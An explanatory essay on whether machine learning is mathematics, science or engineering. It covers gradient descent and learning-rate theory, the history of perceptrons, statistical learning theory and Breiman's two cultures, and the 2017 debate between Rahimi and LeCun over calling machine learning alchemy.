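# Is Machine Learning a Mathematical Science or an Empirical Engineering Field?

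## What would make machine learning mathematics, science or engineering?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which people fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Deep learning, the form behind today's chatbots and image generators, does this with neural networks of many layers, trained by small repeated corrections. Its research papers resemble mathematics papers, with many definitions, equations and theorems. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), fourteen theorists who argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, concede that practitioners still rely on methods that came "largely through trial and error". Researchers have openly argued about whether that is a defect, and what sort of field it makes machine learning, since 2017, when Ali Rahimi likened machine learning to alchemy.

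### How a network trains

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives the output. A loss function measures the gap between the outputs and the correct answers as a single number, and lower is better. Gradient descent, the usual way to reduce the loss, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate, written η, sets how far the weights move. According to the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), small variants of this procedure account for almost all training in deep learning.

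The smallest case of gradient descent has a single weight w, which multiplies the input. Suppose the only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, so the right weight is 3. The loss is half the squared error, and training starts at w = 1. The output is then 2, the error is 4 and the loss is 8. The gradient is −8, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new weight of 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss has dropped to 2.88. A second step takes w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

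The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training, like the number of layers. Researchers train networks to handle new examples, so they separate training error, on the data the network trained on, from test error, on data they held back. A network with low training error and high test error has overfitted. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes such a network as having memorized its examples without generalizing beyond them. A benchmark is a fixed dataset and score on which researchers compare methods; MMLU, for instance, consists of four-choice questions in 57 subjects. In an ablation study, researchers remove parts of a method one at a time to see which matter.

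### Three answers to one question

People who work on machine learning systems disagree about what counts as success. A mathematician wants a theorem, a statement that follows with certainty from its assumptions. A scientist wants an explanation that predicts measurements and withstands attempts to refute it, and an engineer wants a system that works at a price someone will pay. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make nearly the same distinctions and argue that each outlook overlooks something. They argue that proofs usually need assumptions too simple for real systems, while engineering experiments have brought great improvements that often do not carry over to other settings. They themselves take the third, statistical outlook, and their account favors it.

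The choice of learning rate shows how much the outlooks differ. In the one-weight example, each step multiplies the distance from the right answer by 1 − 4η, where η is the learning rate and 4 is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.6 and the weight approaches 3. With η = 0.6, the factor is −1.4 and the weight jumps from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, moving farther from 3 each time. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the general rule that on a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss with curvature S, gradient descent diverges when S exceeds 2/η. This is a complete mathematical answer, exact and with a one-line proof, but only for quadratic losses.

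*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) addresses a more practical problem. Tuning a large network takes a lot of compute, so engineers would like to find the best learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, with more units in each layer. To prove that this works, the paper first has to define "best" and "reuse". The best rate is the one that gives the lowest training loss after a set number of steps. It "transfers" if, as the width grows without limit, it converges in probability to a constant greater than zero, since a network with a learning rate of zero does not train. The paper proves that the best rate transfers under μP, a recipe for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width, but not under the standard recipe. This was the first such proof, and it covers only linear networks, of any depth. These lack the nonlinear functions between layers,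 so they can represent only linear functions, however deep they are. Mathematicians can accept the result as it stands, but engineers, who learn from it why the method might work, still have to test it.

A scientist would ask what happens in a real network at the 2/η threshold. The descent lemma, the standard guarantee in optimization theory, ensures that the loss falls at every step as long as the sharpness (the curvature in the steepest direction) stays below 2/η. Above that value, *Rod Flow* (2026) says, the guarantee "breaks down", and on the bowl the weights diverge. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose by itself and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth, wider each time, and the loss rose, as on the bowl. But then the sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and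 training continued. This cycle repeated for the rest of the run, while the loss fell over the long term. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The explanation comes from approximating the loss to one order higher than usual. The extra term shows that oscillating along the steepest direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. From this Cohen and colleagues derived a differential equation, the central flow, for the smoothed path of the weights. They acknowledge that the derivation is informal, but when they computed the flow for several practical architectures, its predicted loss curves closely matched the real ones. The account has gaps even by a scientist's standard, because it covers only training on the whole dataset at once, whereas practice uses random batches, and it does not explain why the sharpness rises in the first place. But it correctly predicts some behaviour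 of networks that people use, unlike the theorem about bowls. Two years later, *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) supplied the mathematics by deriving the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. The textbook limit, in which the learning rate shrinks to zero, does not work here because the threshold goes to infinity and the network never reaches it, so the paper shrinks one part of the loss function instead.

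An engineer may need none of this. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) wanted to find a learning rate for language models too expensive to train repeatedly. They trained four smaller models, with 550 million to 3 billion weights, at six or seven learning rates each, between 0.00008 and 0.002. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the loss and took the learning rate at its lowest point as the best. After 120 billion tokens (fragments of text), the best rate was 0.000875 for the smallest model and 0.00059 for the largest of the four. They then fitted a power law in model size and amount of data to such values, and used it to calculate the rate for models with 4 and 12 billion weights.

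The test of that answer is whether the large model performs better. After a last phase of training, the 4-billion-parameter model with the fitted rate scored 43.51% on MMLU, against 42.23% for one with settings from μTransfer, the tuning method based on μP. On a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, they scored 42.81% and 40.58%. The gaps are small, but the 12-billion-parameter models ranked in the same order. The weakness is in the extrapolation. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), which used models of 22 to 707 million parameters, found that the best learning rate for the largest models is higher than such a line predicts. The two studies used different models, so the second does not refute the first. Still, Zhou and colleagues say they did not look for the scale at which their extrapolation fails, and without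 an explanation for the fit, it is hard to know where to look.

### Rigor without understanding

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen distinguishes conceptual, epistemic and operational rigor. Conceptual rigor is clarity about concepts, and his main example of its absence is the word "intelligence." Geoffrey Hinton holds that large language models are intelligent, and Yann LeCun that AI systems are not yet as smart as a house cat, but Nguyen thinks they are largely using the word for different things. Epistemic rigor concerns established knowledge, and requires that results reproduce and that someone can predict and explain a system's behavior. Operational rigor concerns reliable performance, which engineers secure through testing, monitoring and benchmarks. These categories do not correspond one to one with the three outlooks. Epistemic rigor includes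 both the theorem about linear networks and the experiments on the edge of stability, and the fitted power law belongs mostly to operational rigor.

Every engineering field has operational rigor, but Nguyen says its relation to understanding differs between fields. In aeronautics, engineers use it to make sure that aircraft behave as a well-understood theory requires. In medicine, it gives reliable results although doctors only partly understand the mechanisms. In deep learning, he argues, theory often neither limits nor predicts how a system will behave or fail, so operational rigor "substitutes for" understanding instead of growing out of it.

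On that description medicine sounds similar to deep learning, yet Nguyen notes that nobody calls medicine alchemy. He gives two reasons for treating them differently. First, researchers in mature sciences can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the cell or the molecule, whereas those studying a network often cannot tell whether a behavior comes from single neurons, the training data or the training procedure. Second, medicine moves more slowly because practical and ethical constraints stop doctors from testing endless variants against a score, while in deep learning the score that measures a system is also the target for improving it. The second reason seems to merit more weight, because it explains how a field could advance so fast with so little understanding.

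"Substitutes" is probably a little too strong. A benchmark score is informative about a system's later use only if the benchmark resembles that use, and judging the resemblance takes knowledge of how networks fail. Nguyen's example is image classifiers that recognize a cow much more readily on grass than on a beach. Someone who tested only on cows in pastures would see a high score and wrongly believe that the classifier could recognize cows anywhere. Nguyen grants this dependence and says that choosing good benchmarks takes epistemic rigor too. He also doesn't think the imbalance between operational and epistemic rigor is inherent to AI. Symbolic AI, the older approach of explicit rules, produced programs whose every operation a person could trace, but they failed outside narrow settings. Theory guided progress in the statistical learning that preceded deep learning. He calls the lead of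 operational rigor "historically contingent", and a later approach could reverse it.

### Why all three pictures fit

LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, offered a classification at the Institute for Advanced Study's workshop *Deep Learning* (2019). He wrote in his abstract that deep learning is partly "engineering science", in which people create new artifacts through theoretical insight, intuition, inspiration from biology and exploration. He described understanding those artifacts as "a kind of 'physical science'" and compared it to thermodynamics, which came after the steam engine. He called empiricism legitimate but inefficient. Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid (2019) add in *A Reflection on Learning from Data* that LeCun counts engineering as a branch of science, which softens the contrast. Mathematics has no separate category in his scheme and appears as a tool, one source of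 ideas among several.

The scheme works because a neural network is an unusual object of study. People built it, as they built the steam engine, but researchers can read the rules that govern it, whereas physicists have to infer the laws of nature from observation. Simon and colleagues list the network's structure, data, loss function and update rule, and point out that a researcher can record every weight at every step. A network is therefore also a fully specified mathematical object, but it is too complicated for anyone to deduce its behavior from its definition, so researchers still have to measure that behavior.

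Much of the best work combines mathematics, science and engineering. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) started from a common practice of holding the learning rate constant for most of training and then lowering it to zero, which makes the loss drop suddenly. They took a theorem that puts an upper limit on the loss for convex problems, roughly those shaped like a single valley, and found that this limit dropped suddenly too when plotted over time. The theorem proves nothing about their training runs, because language models are not convex problems and the runs used a different optimizer. They instead checked it against data, as a scientist would check a model, and then used it, as an engineer would, to choose better learning rates for language models of 124 and 210 million weights. Zhou and colleagues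 also did some science. The theory behind μP holds that, under the standard recipe, certain signals inside a network blow up as the network gets wider. In their models, the signals blew up only when they left out QK-Norm, a newer component that rescales numbers inside the network. This suggests why a rule that once solved a real problem helped them less.

The field's institutions already allow for more than one standard. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asked authors to declare what type of contribution each paper makes for its 2026 meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). Under its reviewing guidelines, referees should judge a theory paper first by whether its claims are correct, and should not penalize it for lacking experiments. A "use-inspired" paper has to address a need that people outside the conference already had. There is no separate type for experiments that aim to explain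 something. The organizers' example of such work, a study of whether small parts of a network can be trained alone, goes under "General", with most other submissions.

That gap matches a complaint that Herrmann and colleagues adopt from Nakkiran and Belkin, who wrote in 2022 that the main conferences give too little recognition to good experimental science that "neither proves a theorem nor improves an application". They observed that reviewers of such papers tend to ask for one or the other. Hardly anyone in these disputes denies that machine learning contains some mathematics, some science and a great deal of engineering. The disputes are about which should lead: whether a method that works needs an explanation before people rely on it, whether an explanation needs a proof, and who should wait when the three progress at different speeds.

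## How did proof and experiment come to compete in machine learning?

The first famous learning machine, the Mark 1 perceptron, came with a proof. Frank Rosenblatt's group built this early neural network in the late 1950s at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and it learned to sort simple images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a machine that filled a room, with random wiring connecting 400 light sensors to 512 "association units". Only the connections from those units to the output had adjustable weights, which electric motors set by turning knobs.

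The machine added up the weights of the active units and output 1 if the total passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a correct output, the weights did not change. If the output was 0 when it should have been 1, the learning rule raised the weight of every active unit by a fixed amount, and after the opposite mistake it lowered them. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 guarantees that if some setting of the weights sorts all the training images correctly, and every image keeps reappearing, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting point. Marvin Minsky, later the perceptron's best-known critic, did not believe this at first, and afterwards expressed "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it.

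The theorem applies only if a task has a solution, and it does not show which tasks do. It also does not predict how well the machine will do on new images, so Rosenblatt's group had to experiment. In a 1958 demonstration, a simulated perceptron judged correctly in 97 of 100 trials whether a square was on the left or the right. It could not have told squares from triangles of similar size in random positions, because it relied on which sensors the figures covered and not on their shape. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation, but The New York Times reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

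### The proofs of 1969

Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, set out in the 1960s to prove what perceptrons could not do. In the simplest case, a perceptron with two inputs must output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must then exceed the threshold by itself, and the threshold cannot be below zero, since the output has to be 0 when both inputs are off. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on, however it is trained. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved much harder results of this kind. One result was that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece if each association unit receives input from only a few points of the image. They later recalled that this proof took them many months, although they had been sure of the result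 beforehand.

Whether the book halted neural network research is disputed. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Dates collected by Olazaran make this doubtful. By the mid-1960s the two other large American projects, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, were already in trouble, partly because nobody had a good method for training more than one layer, and their researchers moved to other work. Rosenblatt's own list of fifteen unsolved problems, published in 1962, included the difficulty of separating a figure from its background, which Minsky and Papert later analysed. Marvin Denicoff, who handled research funding at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants "well before" the book came out.

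The dates do not fully clear Minsky and Papert, however, because Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, and neural network researchers told Olazaran that these had done damage long before they appeared in print. Money was also part of the pair's motive. Minsky said that the neural network groups wanted funds for bigger machines and "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind his and Minsky's research.

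For the history of proof, it is more important that readers stretched the theorems beyond what they covered, which was machines with one layer of adjustable weights. About machines with several layers, the book offered only an intuitive judgement that the extension would be "sterile". David Block, Rosenblatt's colleague, objected in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical. Few people listened, and Papert wrote in 1988 that the field had taken the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". He also complained, in his essay *One AI or Many?*, that the standard history gave him a part in a "romantic story". In a later article, Olazaran attributes the reading of the book as a proof against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters stood to gain from it. He is a sociologist who holds that evidence alone never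 ends a scientific controversy, so one would expect him to find a social cause. But on any view of science, people concluded more than Minsky and Papert had proved.

Neural networks returned in the 1980s with back-propagation, a method for training several layers. It extended a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had devised at Stanford in 1960, but it had no guarantee comparable to Rosenblatt's. With several layers, the loss can have many separate minima, and training may end in any of them. The statistician Leo Breiman trained a small network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct minima, all with about the same test error.

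### Guarantees for learning

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying when success on the training examples carries over to new ones, which the convergence theorem leaves open. Suppose that 1,000 rules guess at random on ten yes-or-no examples. Each rule has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. Someone who picks that rule for its perfect score has learned nothing. Learning always involves picking the best of many rules, so a guarantee has to hold for all of them at once.

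Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, published conditions for such a guarantee in 1971. The guarantee depends on the capacity of the set of rules, which one can measure as the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this with three points, unless the points lie in a row. With four points, no line can produce some of the groupings. When the points are the corners of a square, these include the two-input task that the perceptron cannot solve. If the capacity is limited, with enough examples the training error of every rule will be close to its true error, wherever the examples come from. The perceptron's inability to produce every grouping, which had been held against it, was now also a reason to trust its training score.

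Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, added limits on computing time to the theory of learning. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he asked which kinds of rule a computer can learn if the number of examples and steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The learned rule had to have a small error with high probability, and researchers came to call this "probably approximately correct" learning. Valiant proved that several classes of logical formulas are learnable in roughly this sense. Within this framework, he and Michael Kearns asked whether a procedure that does slightly better than guessing can always be turned into an accurate one. In 1990 Robert Schapire proved that it can, by showing how to convert it. His construction was the origin of boosting, a practical method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

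Theory's greatest practical success was the support vector machine, which Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, traces directly to Vapnik's bounds. The method treats each example as a point in space and looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest gap. The points nearest to the boundary, called support vectors, fix its position. If no flat boundary exists, the user adds new inputs by multiplying the old ones together, which can turn 30 inputs into about 40,000. Vapnik proved that the expected error on new data is no more than the expected number of support vectors divided by one less than the number of examples, so a boundary that depends on few points has little risk of overfitting, even with 40,000 inputs. This contradicted the standard advice, which was to keep the number of inputs small to avoid overfitting.

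Finding that boundary is also a convex problem, with a single valley, so the computer can always find the best solution. Both the quantity to optimize and the guarantee that the optimization would work came from mathematics. On handwritten ZIP code digits, Breiman reported a test error of 4.1% for a support vector machine and 5.1% for a neural network tailored to the task. He wrote that support vector machines were "beginning to supplant" neural networks.

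In a comment on *Statistical Modeling*, David Cox noted that perfect separation is common when there are many variables, and that mainstream statisticians regard it as insecure because slightly different data may shift the boundary. He thought the stability of a given boundary was ultimately an empirical question.

### Did neural networks lose for lack of proofs?

Some neural network researchers remember being shut out in the following years because their methods lacked guarantees. LeCun wrote in his 2017 reply to Rahimi that machine learning had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. In his view, researchers turned to methods with proofs because neural networks' losses were not convex and nobody could prove that training would converge.

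Some work published at the time supports this. In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat wrote that neural networks were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception", a passage quoted in the essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. They argued from theory that a model flexible enough to fit anything needs a huge number of examples to settle on the right answer, and they thought this limit applied to neural networks too. They concluded that designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. The essay calls them "completely wrong" in hindsight, since today's networks are more general than those of 1992 and perform better.

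Breiman's 2001 account does not fit the complaint so well. He describes a research community, centred on the conference now called NeurIPS, that judged every model by its predictive accuracy, and he attributes the success of support vector machines to their better predictions. Methods with little theory behind them could also do well. Breiman's own random forests, which combine the votes of many randomized decision trees, came first on all four datasets where he compared them with 18 methods from an earlier study. He could not fully explain such results, and headed a section of one paper "My kingdom for some good theory". Boosting had theoretical origins, but it also worked much better in practice than anyone could explain.

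LeCun is probably right that theory made people pessimistic about neural networks and made convex methods attractive, but a lack of proofs does not seem to have been enough to exclude a method. Breiman was writing as an advocate of prediction, though, and his account doesn't cover how referees treated neural network papers later in the 2000s. Neural networks also had strong rivals. In 1998 LeCun's group reported an error below 1% on a standard set of handwritten digits, which was excellent but about the same as the best support vector machines achieved, so it made sense to prefer the method that was easier to train and came with a guarantee.

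### Experiments and contests

Pat Langley, an editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, had already made the case for experiment in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988). He argued that "most learning algorithms are too complex for formal analysis" and that researchers should study them as physicists and chemists study matter. He wanted researchers to change one thing at a time, such as the method, a setting or the amount of noise in the data, and measure the effect on performance, rather than only show that a program works.

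Much of his advice is now routine. He recommended "lesion" studies, a term he took from neuroscience for what researchers now call ablation studies. He also wanted every score to have a point of comparison. A program that scores 91% has achieved little if 90% of the examples belong to one class, while 69% is close to the best anyone could expect if 30% of the labels are wrong. He recommended using artificial data alongside real data, because only artificial data lets a researcher vary one property and hold the others fixed.

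Langley hoped that experiments would lead to empirical laws, from which theories could grow, and he thought a gratuitous experiment was no better than a vacuous proof. He also observed that few studies compared several methods on the same tasks, and he expected more of them once standard databases became available. These studies became so common that conferences came to expect long tables comparing a new method with its rivals. Such a table can show which method scored highest without showing why.

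Shared data made contests possible. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected 223,000 images of digits handwritten by more than 2,000 people and invited researchers to read them by machine. Breiman reports that Yali Amit and Donald Geman reached an error of 0.7%, near the limit of human performance, with over 1,000 small decision trees that used simple geometric features. Amit and Geman did not need a theorem to enter their trees, and people who disagreed about how learning works could still agree on the score.

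David Donoho, in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), argues that sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in public challenges account for the speed of recent progress in AI more than any theory or large company. He calls these habits "frictionless reproducibility". In the passage that 2i2c reproduces, he says a challenge needs a public dataset, a numerical measure of success, registered competitors and a public leaderboard. He counts thousands of such challenges, with millions of entries. The statistician Andrew Gelman finds the idea sensible, and in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023) he sees it as the reverse of what happened in social psychology, where results that nobody could replicate did great damage.

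This can speed up research, because a group can download last month's best method, change one part and know by the evening whether the change helped. How much of the progress to credit to it is unclear, because computers became much faster and datasets much larger in the same years. A leaderboard also doesn't show how far the winner is from the best possible method. Bradley Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, compares this with a case from classical statistics. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended one way of estimating the spread of normally distributed data, and in 1920 Ronald Fisher settled the question by proving that another was better than every possible alternative. Efron writes that the leading methods in contests often differ by tiny margins, and that a quite different algorithm might still do much better than all of them.

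### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman's 2001 paper made the dispute between proof and prediction explicit in statistics, an older field closely related to machine learning. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume a formula for how nature produced the data, estimate its constants and draw conclusions from them. Those in the second treat nature as a black box, look for any procedure that predicts its output and judge that procedure on held-out data. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought their commitment to it had produced irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

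Breiman came to this view as a consultant. In the 1970s he tried to use regression to predict Los Angeles ozone levels a day ahead from more than 450 weather variables, but the project failed because the formulas gave too many false alarms. For another project, he built a decision tree of 1,500 yes-or-no questions to tell from a chemical measurement whether a compound contained chlorine, and it was right 95% of the time. When he described the tree method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?" Breiman thought this was the wrong question. He argued that a conclusion drawn from a model is about the model, and applies to nature only if the model resembles nature. The usual checks are bad at revealing whether it does. When he simulated data with seven variables and a curved relationship, standard tests accepted a straight-line model until the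 curvature was extreme.

Cox replied that prediction is often about conditions the data do not cover. A black box may be fine for flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts, where conditions stay much the same. But someone who wants to know what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays cannot test a prediction on held-back data, because none of the data were collected under those conditions. They need some idea of the underlying process. This seems to be the best objection to Breiman, because better scores on held-back data would not resolve it.

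In his reply, Efron described Breiman's position as a case for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He feared that experiments without theory would follow fashion. He wrote that new methods always look better than old ones because their inventors choose favourable examples and tune the old methods less carefully. He accepted that the black boxes worked, but wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes" and concluded that statisticians should produce more theory about them.

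Efron later conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me", a remark that *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* also quotes. He was conceding only that prediction algorithms had taken over. In his 2020 paper, Efron still regards the missing theory as the main obstacle. He also warns that even modest changes in the data after training can considerably raise a prediction algorithm's error, which supports Cox. Robert Kass, another statistician, was still unpersuaded after twenty years. In *The Two Cultures* (2021), he wrote that Breiman had taken one component of science, prediction, and used it to "mischaracterize the whole".

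### The image contest of 2012

Neural networks eventually won acceptance through contests. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet challenge, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures. Their entry's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on image features that people had designed. Margins in such contests are usually small, and this one was too large to attribute to tuning.

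Little in the theory of the previous twenty years had pointed to such a result. The loss was not convex, so nobody could guarantee that training would find a good solution. The network also had about fifty weights for every training picture, which seemed far too many for its training score to show how well it would do on new pictures. A researcher who chose methods by their guarantees would have chosen something else. Breiman had come closer to predicting the result with his slogan that more predictor variables mean more information, which Efron calls "an especially accurate forecast of the deep learning era". But Breiman had foreseen the style of work better than the method, since he expected the gains to come from forests and support vector machines.

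Within a few years neural networks dominated image and speech recognition, leaving theorists with a method that worked but that their results did not explain. Simon and colleagues describe a change in the questions theorists asked. Early theorists asked which functions a simple model could represent, and their successors asked when learning from limited data would carry over to new cases. Deep learning then turned theory from "a largely *mathematical* study of what is possible" into a scientific effort to describe, explain and predict what real networks do.

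This account is a little too neat, because theorists went on proving guarantees and Langley had asked for empirical laws as early as 1988, but it is right about what changed. In the 1990s, a researcher who wanted a theory could pick a method that had one. After 2012, everyone wanted to understand a method that engineers had already chosen, and theorists could no longer replace it with one that was easier to analyse.

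## Is machine learning alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received the "test of time" award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for a paper they had published in 2007, before deep learning became dominant. The paper described random features, a way to approximate kernel machines, the family of methods that includes support vector machines, with less computation. The program computes many random functions of its input and trains only one layer of weights on the results, much as the perceptron did with its random wiring. In an acceptance speech he had written with Recht, Rahimi told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy.

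### The prize talk

Rahimi began by describing the conference as he remembered it from ten years earlier. He joked about a "rigor police" of colleagues who would question anyone whose method lacked a sound argument. A week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that the phrase stood for an inner voice. He and Rahimi still tested their reasoning by asking whether they would dare to present it to four particular people.

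Rahimi granted that the field produced stunning results, but thought that researchers now passed around techniques they did not understand. He said that alchemy had worked too. According to the written version quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, alchemists invented metallurgy and found ways to make medicines, dyes and glass, but they also believed in curing diseases with leeches and turning base metals into gold. Rahimi had no objection to alchemy in a photo-sharing service. He worried that "we are building systems that govern healthcare and mediate our civic dialogue", as Synced (2017) reported from the stage, and that such systems could influence elections. He wanted them to rest on verifiable knowledge.

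He chose his examples to show that even the field's basic tools were unreliable. He trained perhaps the simplest deep network, with two layers and no nonlinear functions, to copy a linear rule. The rule had a condition number of 10^20, meaning it stretched some inputs 10^20 times as much as others. The loss dropped quickly at first, but then gradient descent nearly stalled without having reached a minimum. A colleague objected that 10^20 seemed high, and ordinary computer arithmetic does keep only about 16 digits. But Recht reports that the same thing happens with a condition number of 10^5.

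Stalls of this kind are a known weakness of gradient descent, and classical theory explains them. Suppose a bowl-shaped loss has a curvature of 100,000 in its steepest direction and 1 in its gentlest. The learning rate must then stay below 2/100,000, so each step removes at most 0.002% of the error along the gentlest direction, and halving that error takes about 35,000 steps. Rahimi argued that people whose networks fail to train tend to blame themselves when gradient descent may be at fault. Recht added that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them, so a faster optimizer often fails on those networks or gives worse results on new data.

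Another example was an email from an engineer named Boris, whose model's training had collapsed after someone changed how the software rounded numbers. Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded a setting in Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from its usual 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Recht stood by two other reports, in which just adding numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

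Rahimi's main example was batch normalization, a technique that speeds up training and that almost everyone used. Its inventors said it reduces "internal covariate shift". Rahimi asked if the audience wouldn't like to see evidence for that, learn why this would speed up training, or even know what internal covariate shift was. He did not ask anyone to stop using the technique. He closed by asking for simple experiments and theorems that explain puzzling observations instead of raising scores.

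### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge of alchemy insulting, but "never mind that: It's wrong!" He agreed that understanding is good and said it was the goal of many people at the conference. But he argued that inventing new methods, and even new tricks, is another important goal, and that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come before the theory. His examples were the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science.

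LeCun also gave a reason why the methods came before the theory. Theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, he argued, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. If so, theories normally start with a period when methods work but nobody can explain them. He wrote that blaming the people who built the methods is "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", the physicists who later worked out the theory of heat.

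He also called the criticism dangerous, because he blamed the same attitude for the field's long neglect of neural networks. Researchers had preferred other methods, he wrote, including "1957-style random feature methods", a jab at the prize-winning paper. He compared choosing a worse method because you can prove things about it to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. He wrote that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, he should work on the theory himself.

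Rahimi had not asked researchers to give up methods that lack a theory, though this is a strong reply to anyone who does ask for that. In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said the problem was pedagogy, not a lack of theory, and that "Math for math's sake won't help." Someone like LeCun, who had run more experiments than almost anybody, had good intuitions about what would work, he wrote, but newcomers saw only magic because people described entire models and not the small parts that made them work. He also said that alchemical approaches speed the field up and that he had the "deepest respect" for people who were good at them. He had been trying to fix the problem with a small group for a year, had found the task overwhelming, and meant the talk as a plea for help.

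### A call for better experiments

In the addendum, Recht wrote that he and Rahimi had used "rigor" chiefly to mean "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". He pointed out that the talk mentioned experiments several times and theory hardly at all. In his view, empiricism had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work". He wanted researchers to run controlled experiments to explain complex systems, as physicists do. He also said that he and Rahimi had meant "alchemy" as a name for a method that produces practical results, not as an insult.

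It is easier to believe that Rahimi was asking for experiments than that he meant no insult by "alchemy." He brought up leeches and contrasted alchemy with the "rigorous" knowledge that health care deserves, so the word was not neutral. His praise of a stricter past also made the talk sound like a theorist's complaint, since many people remembered that period for its proofs. Recht admitted that the phrase "rigor police" had backfired. He also reported that Rahimi had panicked on stage and skipped a sentence saying that batch normalization works amazingly well.

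Many people heard the talk as a complaint about theory. LeCun summarized it as being about a lack of "(theoretical) understanding" and responded mostly to the point about theory. Live Science called machine learning "No Better Than Alchemy" in its headline, although the article described a 2018 follow-up paper by Rahimi and colleagues that proposed experiments, such as ablation studies. Others in the audience understood Rahimi at once, including Abel, who published his notes on the conference and took the talk as a call for more rigor in experiments, methods and evaluation, and not necessarily for more theory.

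In his blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár was comfortable with methods that had no theory, but not with papers whose evaluation lacked rigor. He thought LeCun was arguing against points Rahimi had not made. LeCun had recalled that reviewers once rejected neural networks for lacking guarantees. Huszár responded that reviewers now rejected ideas for falling short of the best score, which he considered just as unfair. Explaining why an existing method works earned little credit under either standard.

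Huszár also said that when he found theoretical problems in two published methods, people told him not to worry because the methods worked on real problems. He disagreed, arguing that a method that works for different reasons than its authors gave is a problem even if it scores well. People rely on the explanation of a method when they change it or apply it to something new, so a false explanation will mislead them, even if those who use the method as it is need only the scores.

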